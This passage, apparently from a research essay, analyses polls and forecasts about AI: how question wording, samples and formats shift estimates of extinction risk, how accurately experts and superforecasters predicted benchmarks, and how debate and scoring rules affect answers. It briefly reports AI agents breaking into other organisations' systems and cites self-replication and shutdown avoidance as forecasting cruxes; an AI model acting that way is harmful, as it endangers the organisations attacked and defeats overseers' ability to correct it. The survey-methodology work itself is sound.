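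Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is also a much weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause the end". YouGov's respondents could count every technology, including AI, so with the same wording they should have been at least as concerned as Quinnipiac's. But only 41% were concerned, 32 percentage points fewer than in the Quinnipiac poll, and 45% were not. The other 14% gave neither answer, compared with 2% in the Quinnipiac poll. Excluding them from both polls narrows the gap only to about 27 points, so most of it must come from the wording, the dates and the samples.

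A condition in the question can also raise the figure. Bryson Gillette polled 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). About half said serious harm was "very likely" if developers built AI without proper safeguards. Someone who expects proper safeguards could give that answer without being worried.

The hardest gap to explain is between Yahoo/YouGov's 53% and Jain's 27%, since both concern likelihood. Jain's lower figure is the later one, so growing alarm can't explain the gap. It may partly reflect Jain's sample, which was registered voters. Wording may also contribute, because "destroy humanity" is looser than "go extinct", and people may say that AI will destroy humanity when they mean that it will ruin what makes life human. The claim in Jain's headline that a quarter of voters "don't care"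 about extinction is based only on their not naming AI as one of their two most important issues.

### When every prediction seems likely

Yahoo/YouGov's respondents rated five predictions about AI, and a majority called each of them likely.

| Prediction | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 63% |
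| AI will improve but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
| AI will help solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 60% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53% |

At least 24% of the sample (61 + 63 − 100) must have said both that AI is likely never to surpass human intelligence and that it is likely to become too intellectually advanced to control. This suggests agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with any statement a surveyor gives them.

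Another possible explanation is that respondents had no "not sure" or middle option, so an unsure person may have chosen "somewhat likely" as the mildest way to avoid dismissing a prediction. The previous question, about AI's effect on humanity, did include such options, and over two-fifths of the sample chose them (13% "not sure" and 29% "equally positive and negative").

In the earlier question, only 47% said that AI's effect on humanity would be mostly negative. So at least 6% of respondents, more than a tenth of the 53% who thought AI likely to destroy humanity, did not expect its effect to be mostly negative. It is hard to see what they could have meant by both answers.

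Pew Research Center often offers "not sure" as an answer. Eileen Yam, who works on these surveys at Pew, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that on some AI questions the percentage choosing it reaches the high teens or low twenties. Without that option, a pollster would count those people as having opinions.

A randomised experiment could separate these explanations. Half the sample would rate "AI will destroy humanity" and the other half "AI will never destroy humanity", with a random half of each group also offered "not sure". If agreement bias were strong, majorities would call both statements likely. YouGov could have done this, since in the same October poll it randomly split its sample for a question about demolishing the East Wing of the White House and showed one half a quotation from President Trump praising the project. Disapproval barely differed, at 57% without the quotation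 and 59% with it.

Experiments of this kind on AI risk are hard to find. The closest is the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of percentages with odds, in which the same people received both versions. Researchers therefore have to infer the effects of wording in public polls mostly by comparing separate polls, which also differ in other ways.

### Random panels and volunteers

The pollsters also recruit respondents in different ways. For a probability panel, an organisation picks addresses or phone numbers at random and invites the people it reaches, so nobody can join without an invitation, whereas anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel such as YouGov's. YouGov selects and weights respondents from its panel to match the adult population (YouGov, 2025). As in the surveys of researchers, weighting can't correct for differences in opinion between people who volunteer and otherwise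 similar people who don't.

Some volunteers also answer carelessly. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, gives an extreme example from outside AI. In an opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to its probability panel, it found 3%. If a share c of respondents agrees with everything, then

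reported share = c + (1 − c) × share among everyone else.

Respondents who say yes to everything would have to make up about 18% of a sample to raise a result from 3% to 20%. A much smaller share could matter in YouGov's poll. If 5% of the October sample called every prediction likely, the share of the rest who expected AI to destroy humanity would be 50.5%, and the headline majority would almost disappear. Respondents who click at random would distort this result less, because they pull results towards 50% and it was already close to that.

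But opt-in panels don't explain why some polls are so much more alarming than others. The highest figure in the first table, 73%, comes from Quinnipiac, which calls randomly generated phone numbers, and one of the lowest, 41%, comes from YouGov's opt-in panel.

### Too fast, or time to slow down?

Questions about the pace of AI allow a closer comparison. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists five polls with their exact wording. The share of respondents saying that AI is moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop, ranged from 55% to 77%.

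| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI "moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace"? | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 43% slow down, 12% stop |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 47% slow down, 30% stop |
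| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% too quickly |

The Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polls make the most useful pair. They took place at almost the same time, and both used random samples. (AP-NORC interviewed a probability panel online and by phone, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.) Their results differ by 13 points, while the margin of error for the difference is about

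√(3.5² + 2.9²) ≈ 4.5 points.

Chance, date and volunteering can therefore be set aside as explanations. The wording is the more likely cause, though talking to an interviewer instead of filling in a web page may have had some effect. Quinnipiac gave people a reason to choose "stop" or "slow down", which was that somebody would check the systems' safety in the meantime, but no reason to choose the other two answers.

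CBS also offered four choices from stopping to speeding up, but didn't mention safety checks. Only 12% chose "stop", compared with 30% in the Quinnipiac poll, and 37% wanted to keep the current pace, compared with 14%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's respondents may have agreed, since a halt until someone has evaluated the systems is much milder than an indefinite one. The different samples and the week between the polls could also account for part of the gap.

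YouGov ran both the CBS poll and the Economist poll, so the 16-point gap between 55% and 71% is unlikely to come from a difference in panels. The later poll covered only registered voters and took place after two more weeks of public argument over AI. The questions also differed. A person can think AI is advancing too quickly and still not want American companies to slow down, perhaps because they expect China to carry on. Among Republicans, 41% told CBS that companies should slow down or stop, while between 54% and 59% said in the Fox, AP-NORC and Economist polls that AI was moving too fast, so whether most Republicans appear to want slower AI depends on the question.

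Fox's 59% in January and the Economist's 71% in October are the best evidence in this group that opinion changed, because they come from similar questions to the same kind of respondent. Other polls make a steady rise less certain. Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) reports that 44% said in April that AI was developing too quickly, well below Fox's figure from three months earlier. Mitchell (2026), in *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society*, quotes a Pew figure of 63% from a study published by June, nearly the same as AP-NORC's 64% in late September.

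### Asking just after the warnings

Four of these five polls followed a run of alarming news. AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems, and around 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Politico's poll on the destruction of humanity began the next day. People who rarely think about a subject tend to base their answers on what they have heard recently, so a poll taken that week may have measured a reaction that would fade within months.

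Quinnipiac asked both before and after the news whether respondents expected AI to do more harm or more good in their daily lives. In March, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good, compared with 53% and 34% in late September. The warnings apparently did not change this opinion, though a person could easily become more afraid of extinction without changing their mind about chatbots and customer service. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18–21 September, describes the mood very differently.

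An older pair of polls suggests that concern about extinction itself can subside. In 2023, a year of widely publicised open letters about AI, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. By late 2024 the share was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. Repeating Politico's question in a month with little AI news would show whether the 63% lasts.

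### More negative than positive

Roser compared five 2026 surveys of Americans, all using random samples, and found more negative than positive views in every one, though the balance varied a great deal.

- Pew asked about feelings and offered a middle answer, which 37% took. 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% more excited than concerned, a ratio of nearly six to one.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about AI's impact on the country over ten years. In its February–March round, 42% expected a negative impact and 17% a positive one, or five to two, with 32% saying "equal" and 9% "not sure".
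- Quinnipiac's harm-or-good question in March had no middle answer, and its 55% and 34% make a ratio of about eight to five.

The share of people who appear positive about AI is almost four times as high in the Quinnipiac poll as in Pew's. Part of the gap arises because one poll asks about feelings toward AI and the other about expectations for one's own life, and part comes from the middle option. A reader can rely on these results for the direction of opinion but not for the size of the majority.

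Pew's question also has the longest record. Pew Research Center (2026) concludes that Americans "have grown more concerned about AI over time", and the share more concerned than excited did rise from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. But nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, when it jumped from 38% to 52%. It has stayed between 50% and 52% ever since. (As Roser notes, the 2021 version began with a definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", so that year is not strictly comparable.)

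Whether the public leans positive or negative about AI also depends on the topic and the country. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a survey of 2,519 adults, more agreed that AI in science makes life better (45%) than worse (35%). Views in other countries differ far more. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of the 37 countries it polled.

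### The same questions for experts and the public

In 2024, Pew put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Similarly, 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public. Because the wording was the same, differences this large must come mainly from who was asked, although the experts who replied may not have been typical of their field.

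Elon University's *Poll* (2025) found similar results when it asked 1,005 adults questions that Elon had already asked several hundred experts. Members of the public were considerably more negative than the experts about how AI will affect people's curiosity, creativity and decision-making, and more likely to say they didn't know.

Neither comparison shows that experts think a catastrophe is less likely than the public does. Many optimists in the AI Impacts survey still saw a risk of catastrophe. The public felt worse about AI than the experts did, but on LEAP's question about a smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050, the public's median estimate was 35% and the experts' was 62%.

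## Which groups and question formats have forecast AI progress best?

Forecasts of human-level AI and extinction can't be scored yet, but some of the same groups have also predicted nearer events, such as AI exam results and benchmark scores. Enough of those predictions can now be checked to compare the groups' accuracy.

### How to score a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

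Brier score = average of (p − o)²,

where p is the probability someone gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three AI milestones chances of 80%, 30% and 10%, and the first and third happen. The score is

(0.2² + 0.3² + 0.9²) / 3 ≈ 0.31.

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The forecaster gave the correct outcome better than even odds on two of the three milestones but still scored worse than that, because squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33.

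Some questions are easier than others, so Brier scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions. They can still show where a forecaster does well. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) reports a score of 0.22 on a set of his own AI predictions. He made the best ones by extrapolating from figures, and the worse ones by relying on a few bullish experts or a vague sense of which fields were "hot".

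### The milestones of 2016

In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers when 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing Python code, would become feasible. Levermore (2023) checked the answers six and a half years later. The researchers' median forecasts implied that about nine tasks would be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that ten were. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21. It worsened to about 0.27 when Levermore multiplied every predicted wait by 1.5, and to 0.29 when Levermore divided the waits by 1.5, so the researchers had the overall pace about right.

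The researchers were much worse at predicting which tasks would come first. Levermore rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%. Six of the 24 tasks at 10% had happened, as had three of the seven at 50% and the only one at 90%. Giving all 32 tasks the same 31% chance would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the researchers' score, although nobody in 2016 could have known that 31% was the right number. The rounding makes the researchers look slightly worse than they were. The verdicts on whether tasks had happened are also partly subjective, and reversing one for a task at 10% would change the score by 0.025.

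Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers. The shortest period in the fixed-years questions was ten years, so the earliest answers could not be scored until mid-2026, and nobody seems to have published a score for them. Levermore's judgments of which tasks had happened do allow a rough check. The fixed-probabilities group gave 15 of the tasks an even chance of happening within exactly ten years, and six of those (40%) had already happened by February 2023, with more than three years left.

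For one of the 15 tasks, writing a top-forty song, the fixed-years group put the chance within ten years at only 27.5%. If every task had shown that gap, the fixed-years answers could score better only if fewer than about 39% of the tasks came true (the midpoint between 27.5% and 50%), and at least that share already has. But the gap is usually smaller. In a sample of ten tasks, Levermore found that the fixed-years answers implied later dates for five, the same for three and earlier for two. A smaller gap moves the break-even point closer to 50%, so the result depends on what has happened since 2023.

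Fixed-probabilities answers have therefore probably been more accurate so far. But the format tends to produce earlier dates, which score well whenever progress is fast, so this wouldn't show that naming a year helps people think more clearly.

### Superforecasters and experts

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had reached their resolution dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities participants gave in 2022 to AI achievements that later occurred.

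| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Scored as four yes-or-no events, these forecasts give Brier scores of about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, both far worse than answering 50% on every question. But all four events happened, so answering 100% on every question would have earned a perfect score. The four results also came from the same wave of progress, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

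The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate only on AI.

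Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could explain. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions suited these formulas because they concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

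Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, several times the gap between groups. So combining forecasts mattered more than choosing between experts and superforecasters, though even the combined forecasts didn't clearly beat the trend.

### Enthusiasts looking one year ahead

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its followers to forecast the coming year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the results. Most of the 421 respondents heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad. Their views were therefore much closer to those of the AI safety community than to those of AI researchers in general.

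| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
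| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, helped by a little luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were too low and later ones were slightly too high, so the combined median was almost exactly right.

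The largest error was on revenue, which respondents underestimated. The starting figure was out of date, but correcting it to $6.4 billion and tripling it, as the more optimistic forecasters did, would still have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents were also overconfident about revenue, though not, on the whole, about the five benchmarks. They could give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and 58% of those ranges did for revenue, compared with between 70% and 87% for the benchmarks.

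These forecasters can't be ranked against the XPT's participants, because they were forecasting one year ahead instead of about three and could already see how quickly scores were rising.

### LEAP's first results

In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

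A reader pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 raised the number that AI could solve by only two. The jump in ability is therefore smaller than it looks from the percentages, but the panel was forecasting the best single model's score, and its forecast was far too low.

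LEAP's forecasters also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. The expert medians in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Smithsonian Magazine reported that, within a year of the survey, OpenAI's agents had solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Then, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines of computer code, which independent mathematicians verified with several proof-checking programs.

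LEAP's experts will probably lose points for giving 2027 too high a probability. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution, and Clay waits at least two years after publication. To count for 2027, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland describes noticing this rule and giving 2027 only 2%. He gave 2030 40%, double the median, and will score much better if Clay accepts either proof in time. A good score can therefore reflect close reading of the rules, as for 2027, or correctly expecting faster progress, as it would for 2030.

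Other forecasts were further off. The 17 people who answered a similar question on Metaculus (2024) had a median of December 2035, though their question required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result. In 2016, AI researchers gave AI an even chance of proving top theorems within 50 years. That milestone also requires AI to come up with the theorems, so solving famous problems doesn't fully meet it, but it no longer looks 40 years away.

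LEAP's third test uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked respondents to forecast the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and had risen to 3.1 hours before it closed.

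METR's next big update doesn't settle the question directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours, but at the easier standard of 50% success. It also uses new tasks, which *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as much longer and more open-ended than the old ones.

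It is fairer to compare forecasts with results by how fast time horizons grew than by how long they were. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The median expert forecast implied growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December, which means doubling about every seven months. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as the median expert expected.

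If the 80% horizon grew at the same pace from its level in May, it passed eight hours around October 2026. The median expert had expected that in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028. The superforecasters were closer this time, while the experts had been closer in the XPT.

### Did forecasters expect too little?

Most of the forecasts that have missed since 2022 underestimated AI progress. These include the forecasts for all four AI results in the XPT, LEAP's three, and AI Digest's forecasts for revenue, cybersecurity and computer use. But AI Digest's respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and the level of public concern, and the errors on the 2016 milestones roughly cancelled out.

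LEAP's results exaggerate how much forecasters underestimate AI progress. A forecast of 14% for 2026 can be proved too low as early as January, but it can't be proved too high until the year is over. Forecasts that fail before their deadlines will therefore nearly always be ones that expected too little progress. The XPT and AI Digest results don't have this problem, because the organisers scored the forecasts when they fell due, whether they were too high or too low.

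### A rule for moving the long-range dates

The simplest correction would be to shorten the long-range forecasts by the same factor as the short-range ones. In Wave 8, LEAP's median expert expected AGI in 2050, if it comes this century. If progress is twice as fast as experts thought, that 24-year wait becomes 12 years, and the date becomes 2038.

This assumes that the whole wait depends on the kind of progress that benchmarks measure. A more careful rule is

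new wait = old wait × (s/k + 1 − s),

where k is how many times faster progress has been than people expected, and s is the share of the wait that depends on it. With k at 2 and s at one half, the wait falls to 18 years and the date to 2044. With s at one fifth, the date is about 2048.

Nobody has measured s, and much of the disagreement between people with early and late timelines is about its value. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades. They disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much those scores indicate about progress towards AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it later (p = 0.39).

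The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the respondents' accuracy "would naively indicate" that HLMI is on track for 2030, their median date. The inference is naive because someone who expected HLMI in 2045 could have forecast the benchmarks just as well.

Some evidence suggests that s is well below one. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons at 80% success estimated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

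The strongest argument for a large correction is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, faster progress now brings still faster progress later, and a fixed k is too cautious. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts sharply on this basis. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's entire human research staff before 2029. By November they all thought it likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Evidence about what drives progress is a better reason to move a date than a missed benchmark forecast. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and its estimate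 covers only one company.

The correction should use only surprises that came after the forecast. LEAP's Wave 8 experts already knew about GPT-5.2's programming score, so moving their dates earlier because of it would count it twice. The measured k should also shrink towards 1, because the recent misses overlap and the 2016 milestones showed no need for a correction. With k at 1.5 and s at one half, a forecast of 2050 becomes 2046. On this evidence, taking a few years off is easier to defend than halving the wait.

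### From benchmarks to extinction

In the XPT, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' estimates of extinction risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably more or less worried than the rest.

Predicting an AI system's mathematics score mostly means following a trend. Predicting extinction also requires judging whether people will be able to control much more capable systems, how governments will react and whether survivors could recover, and no trend covers these. Extinction forecasters most need to distinguish between small probabilities, a skill the Brier score hardly measures. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 3% scores less than 0.001 worse than one of 0.38%.

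Still, the lack of correlation is only weak evidence that there is no link. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on each person's accuracy score, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Also, few of the questions were about AI.

The strongest reason to think that benchmark forecasts say something about extinction is that the risk has two parts:

chance of extinction from AGI = chance that AGI arrives in time × chance that it then causes extinction.

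Benchmark results bear on how likely AGI is by 2070. In the XPT's follow-up, the superforecasters' median risk estimate rose about fourfold when they had to assume AGI by that date. So if recent progress convinced them that AGI by 2070 was nearly certain, their own answers would imply a risk of up to about 1%. That would still be only a sixth of the experts' estimate under the same assumption. The remaining gap is about how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived, and a mathematics medal has no bearing on that.

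The first part will be tested again in 2030. On one XPT question, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

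## Which ways of asking give more trustworthy estimates?

Surveyors can check whether a way of asking removes a known source of error, such as a misread question, and whether it introduces a new one. They can't compare methods by the accuracy of the extinction forecasts they produce, because those forecasts haven't been scored.

### Testing questions before using them

People who misunderstand a question still give plausible numbers, so the mistake is hard to spot in the results. AI Impacts improved its wording through think-aloud tests, in which people explained what they thought each question meant. These tests are easy to run, but the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates remained. The pseudonymous writer titotal reports in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the Forecasting Research Institute left a LEAP question about students' use of AI out of its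 analysis because too many people had misread it.

Precise definitions reduce misreading, but they can exclude outcomes people care about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. That definition is much clearer than "severe disempowerment", but it leaves out a world in which people live comfortably under permanent AI rule. One reader of the results, who thought extinction made up perhaps a fifth of the probability of extremely bad outcomes from AI, found the focus on extinction confusing.

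Better definitions won't make experts agree either. Sarma and colleagues conclude that people still disagree substantially about AGI even when they use the same definition and have the same information.

Assigning several wordings at random shows how much the wording matters, provided that the surveyors publish every result. Otherwise they could test four versions and report the one they liked. The method can't show which version is right, and it needs a large sample. If n people split evenly between two wordings, the standard error of the difference between the two means is

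√(s²/(n/2) + s²/(n/2)) = 2s/√n,

twice the standard error for the whole sample. With 1,321 people and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, that is about 1.3 points, so even a small effect would show up. With the 59 people from the AI safety summit it would be about six points, and only a large effect would.

Reference events are a more doubtful remedy. They remind people how small a probability can be, but the institute's odds experiment suggests that they can also pull answers towards the numbers on the list. Surveyors using them should randomly vary the list and check whether the answers change with it.

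Even an ordinary background figure in a question can make the answers hard to interpret. LEAP told its panellists that generative AI assisted with 2% of American work hours, and the median expert forecast 18% by 2030. A newer version of the source then put the starting figure at about 4.1%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the forecast as roughly four times the current level, although the experts had forecast nine times the level they were shown. If they had seen the newer figure, experts who were thinking in multiples would have answered about 37%, while those who had a particular level in mind would have stayed at 18%. LEAP could have tested how the experts were thinking by showing different starting figures to different people.

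A single number also doesn't show how much someone knows. A person who has no idea whether AI will cause a catastrophe may answer 50%, and so may someone who has studied the evidence and found it balanced. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests using two numbers. If a die has a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides you can't see, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 (its "belief") and at most 4/6 (its "plausibility"). Asking for both numbers would distinguish ignorance from a balanced judgement, though the answers would be harder to combine and score.

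### Does debate bring people together?

The XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, was designed to improve forecasts through argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with incentives for writing arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. At the end, the median expert still put the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

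The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, so the ratio between them shrank from twelve to about eight. Persuasion may have contributed little to this. The superforecasters moved away from the experts' position, and the experts' median may have fallen partly because the group's membership changed, since 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that few minds changed, even among the most active participants.

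Several participants blamed the format. They debated mostly through written comments, and one said replies usually took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. Each team had about a dozen members, most of them anonymous, and another participant suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. People suggested video calls and teams of three to five.

The institute's follow-up in April and May 2023 fixed some of these problems. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven concerned and eleven sceptical participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, writing to one another and talking on video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community.

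| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

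The gap in the headline estimate shrank by about a fifth, but not all of that change came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had become more attentive to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The project did more to identify where the two groups disagreed than to bring them closer together. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at most mental work this century. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to become far more capable than humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others.

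Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had gained dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average.

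This is disappointing, but it would be surprising if one question did much more. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both see a 20% chance of some event by 2030. (The numbers combine two separate examples from the institute.) If the event happens, the concerned person will drop to 6.2% and the sceptic will rise to 3.37%. To be consistent, they must move to 29.7% and 0.41% if it doesn't. The average gap afterwards is

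0.2 × (6.2 − 3.37) + 0.8 × (29.7 − 0.41) ≈ 24 points,

which is exactly where they started. An event can narrow the gap on average only if the two sides also disagree about how likely it is.

Experience in other fields suggests that adversarial collaborators rarely win each other over. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had taken part in such projects, about 34% of answers described a change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% were some version of "it's complicated". Debate will probably not produce one agreed estimate, but it will probably help survey designers decide what to ask next.

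### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Forecasters who expect to be paid for accuracy have a reason to think hard and report honestly. If the event is decades away, a surveyor can instead base each person's payment on other people's answers.

In reciprocal scoring, two groups forecast the same event, and each person earns more the closer they come to the other group's median. If you trust the other group to weigh the evidence well, your best guess at their median is also your best guess at the truth, so your best strategy is to report it.

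The method fails when people expect the others to be wrong. Suppose Dana privately puts the risk at 20% but expects the other group's median to be 5%. With a squared penalty, she would expect to lose (0.20 − 0.05)² = 0.0225 by answering 20% and nothing by answering 5%. If everyone in both groups privately believes 20% and thinks the others believe 5%, they will all answer 5% and receive full payment, even though none of them believes that figure.

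The XPT gave bonuses partly for predicting other participants' forecasts, and the people who did this best gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. They may have been better forecasters in general, but people also often assume that others think as they do. Because most participants gave low estimates, someone with a low estimate could predict the others well by making this assumption, without special skill.

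Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how many people will give each answer. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose a survey asks researchers whether the risk from AI is at least 10%. On average they predict that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. The score for an answer is

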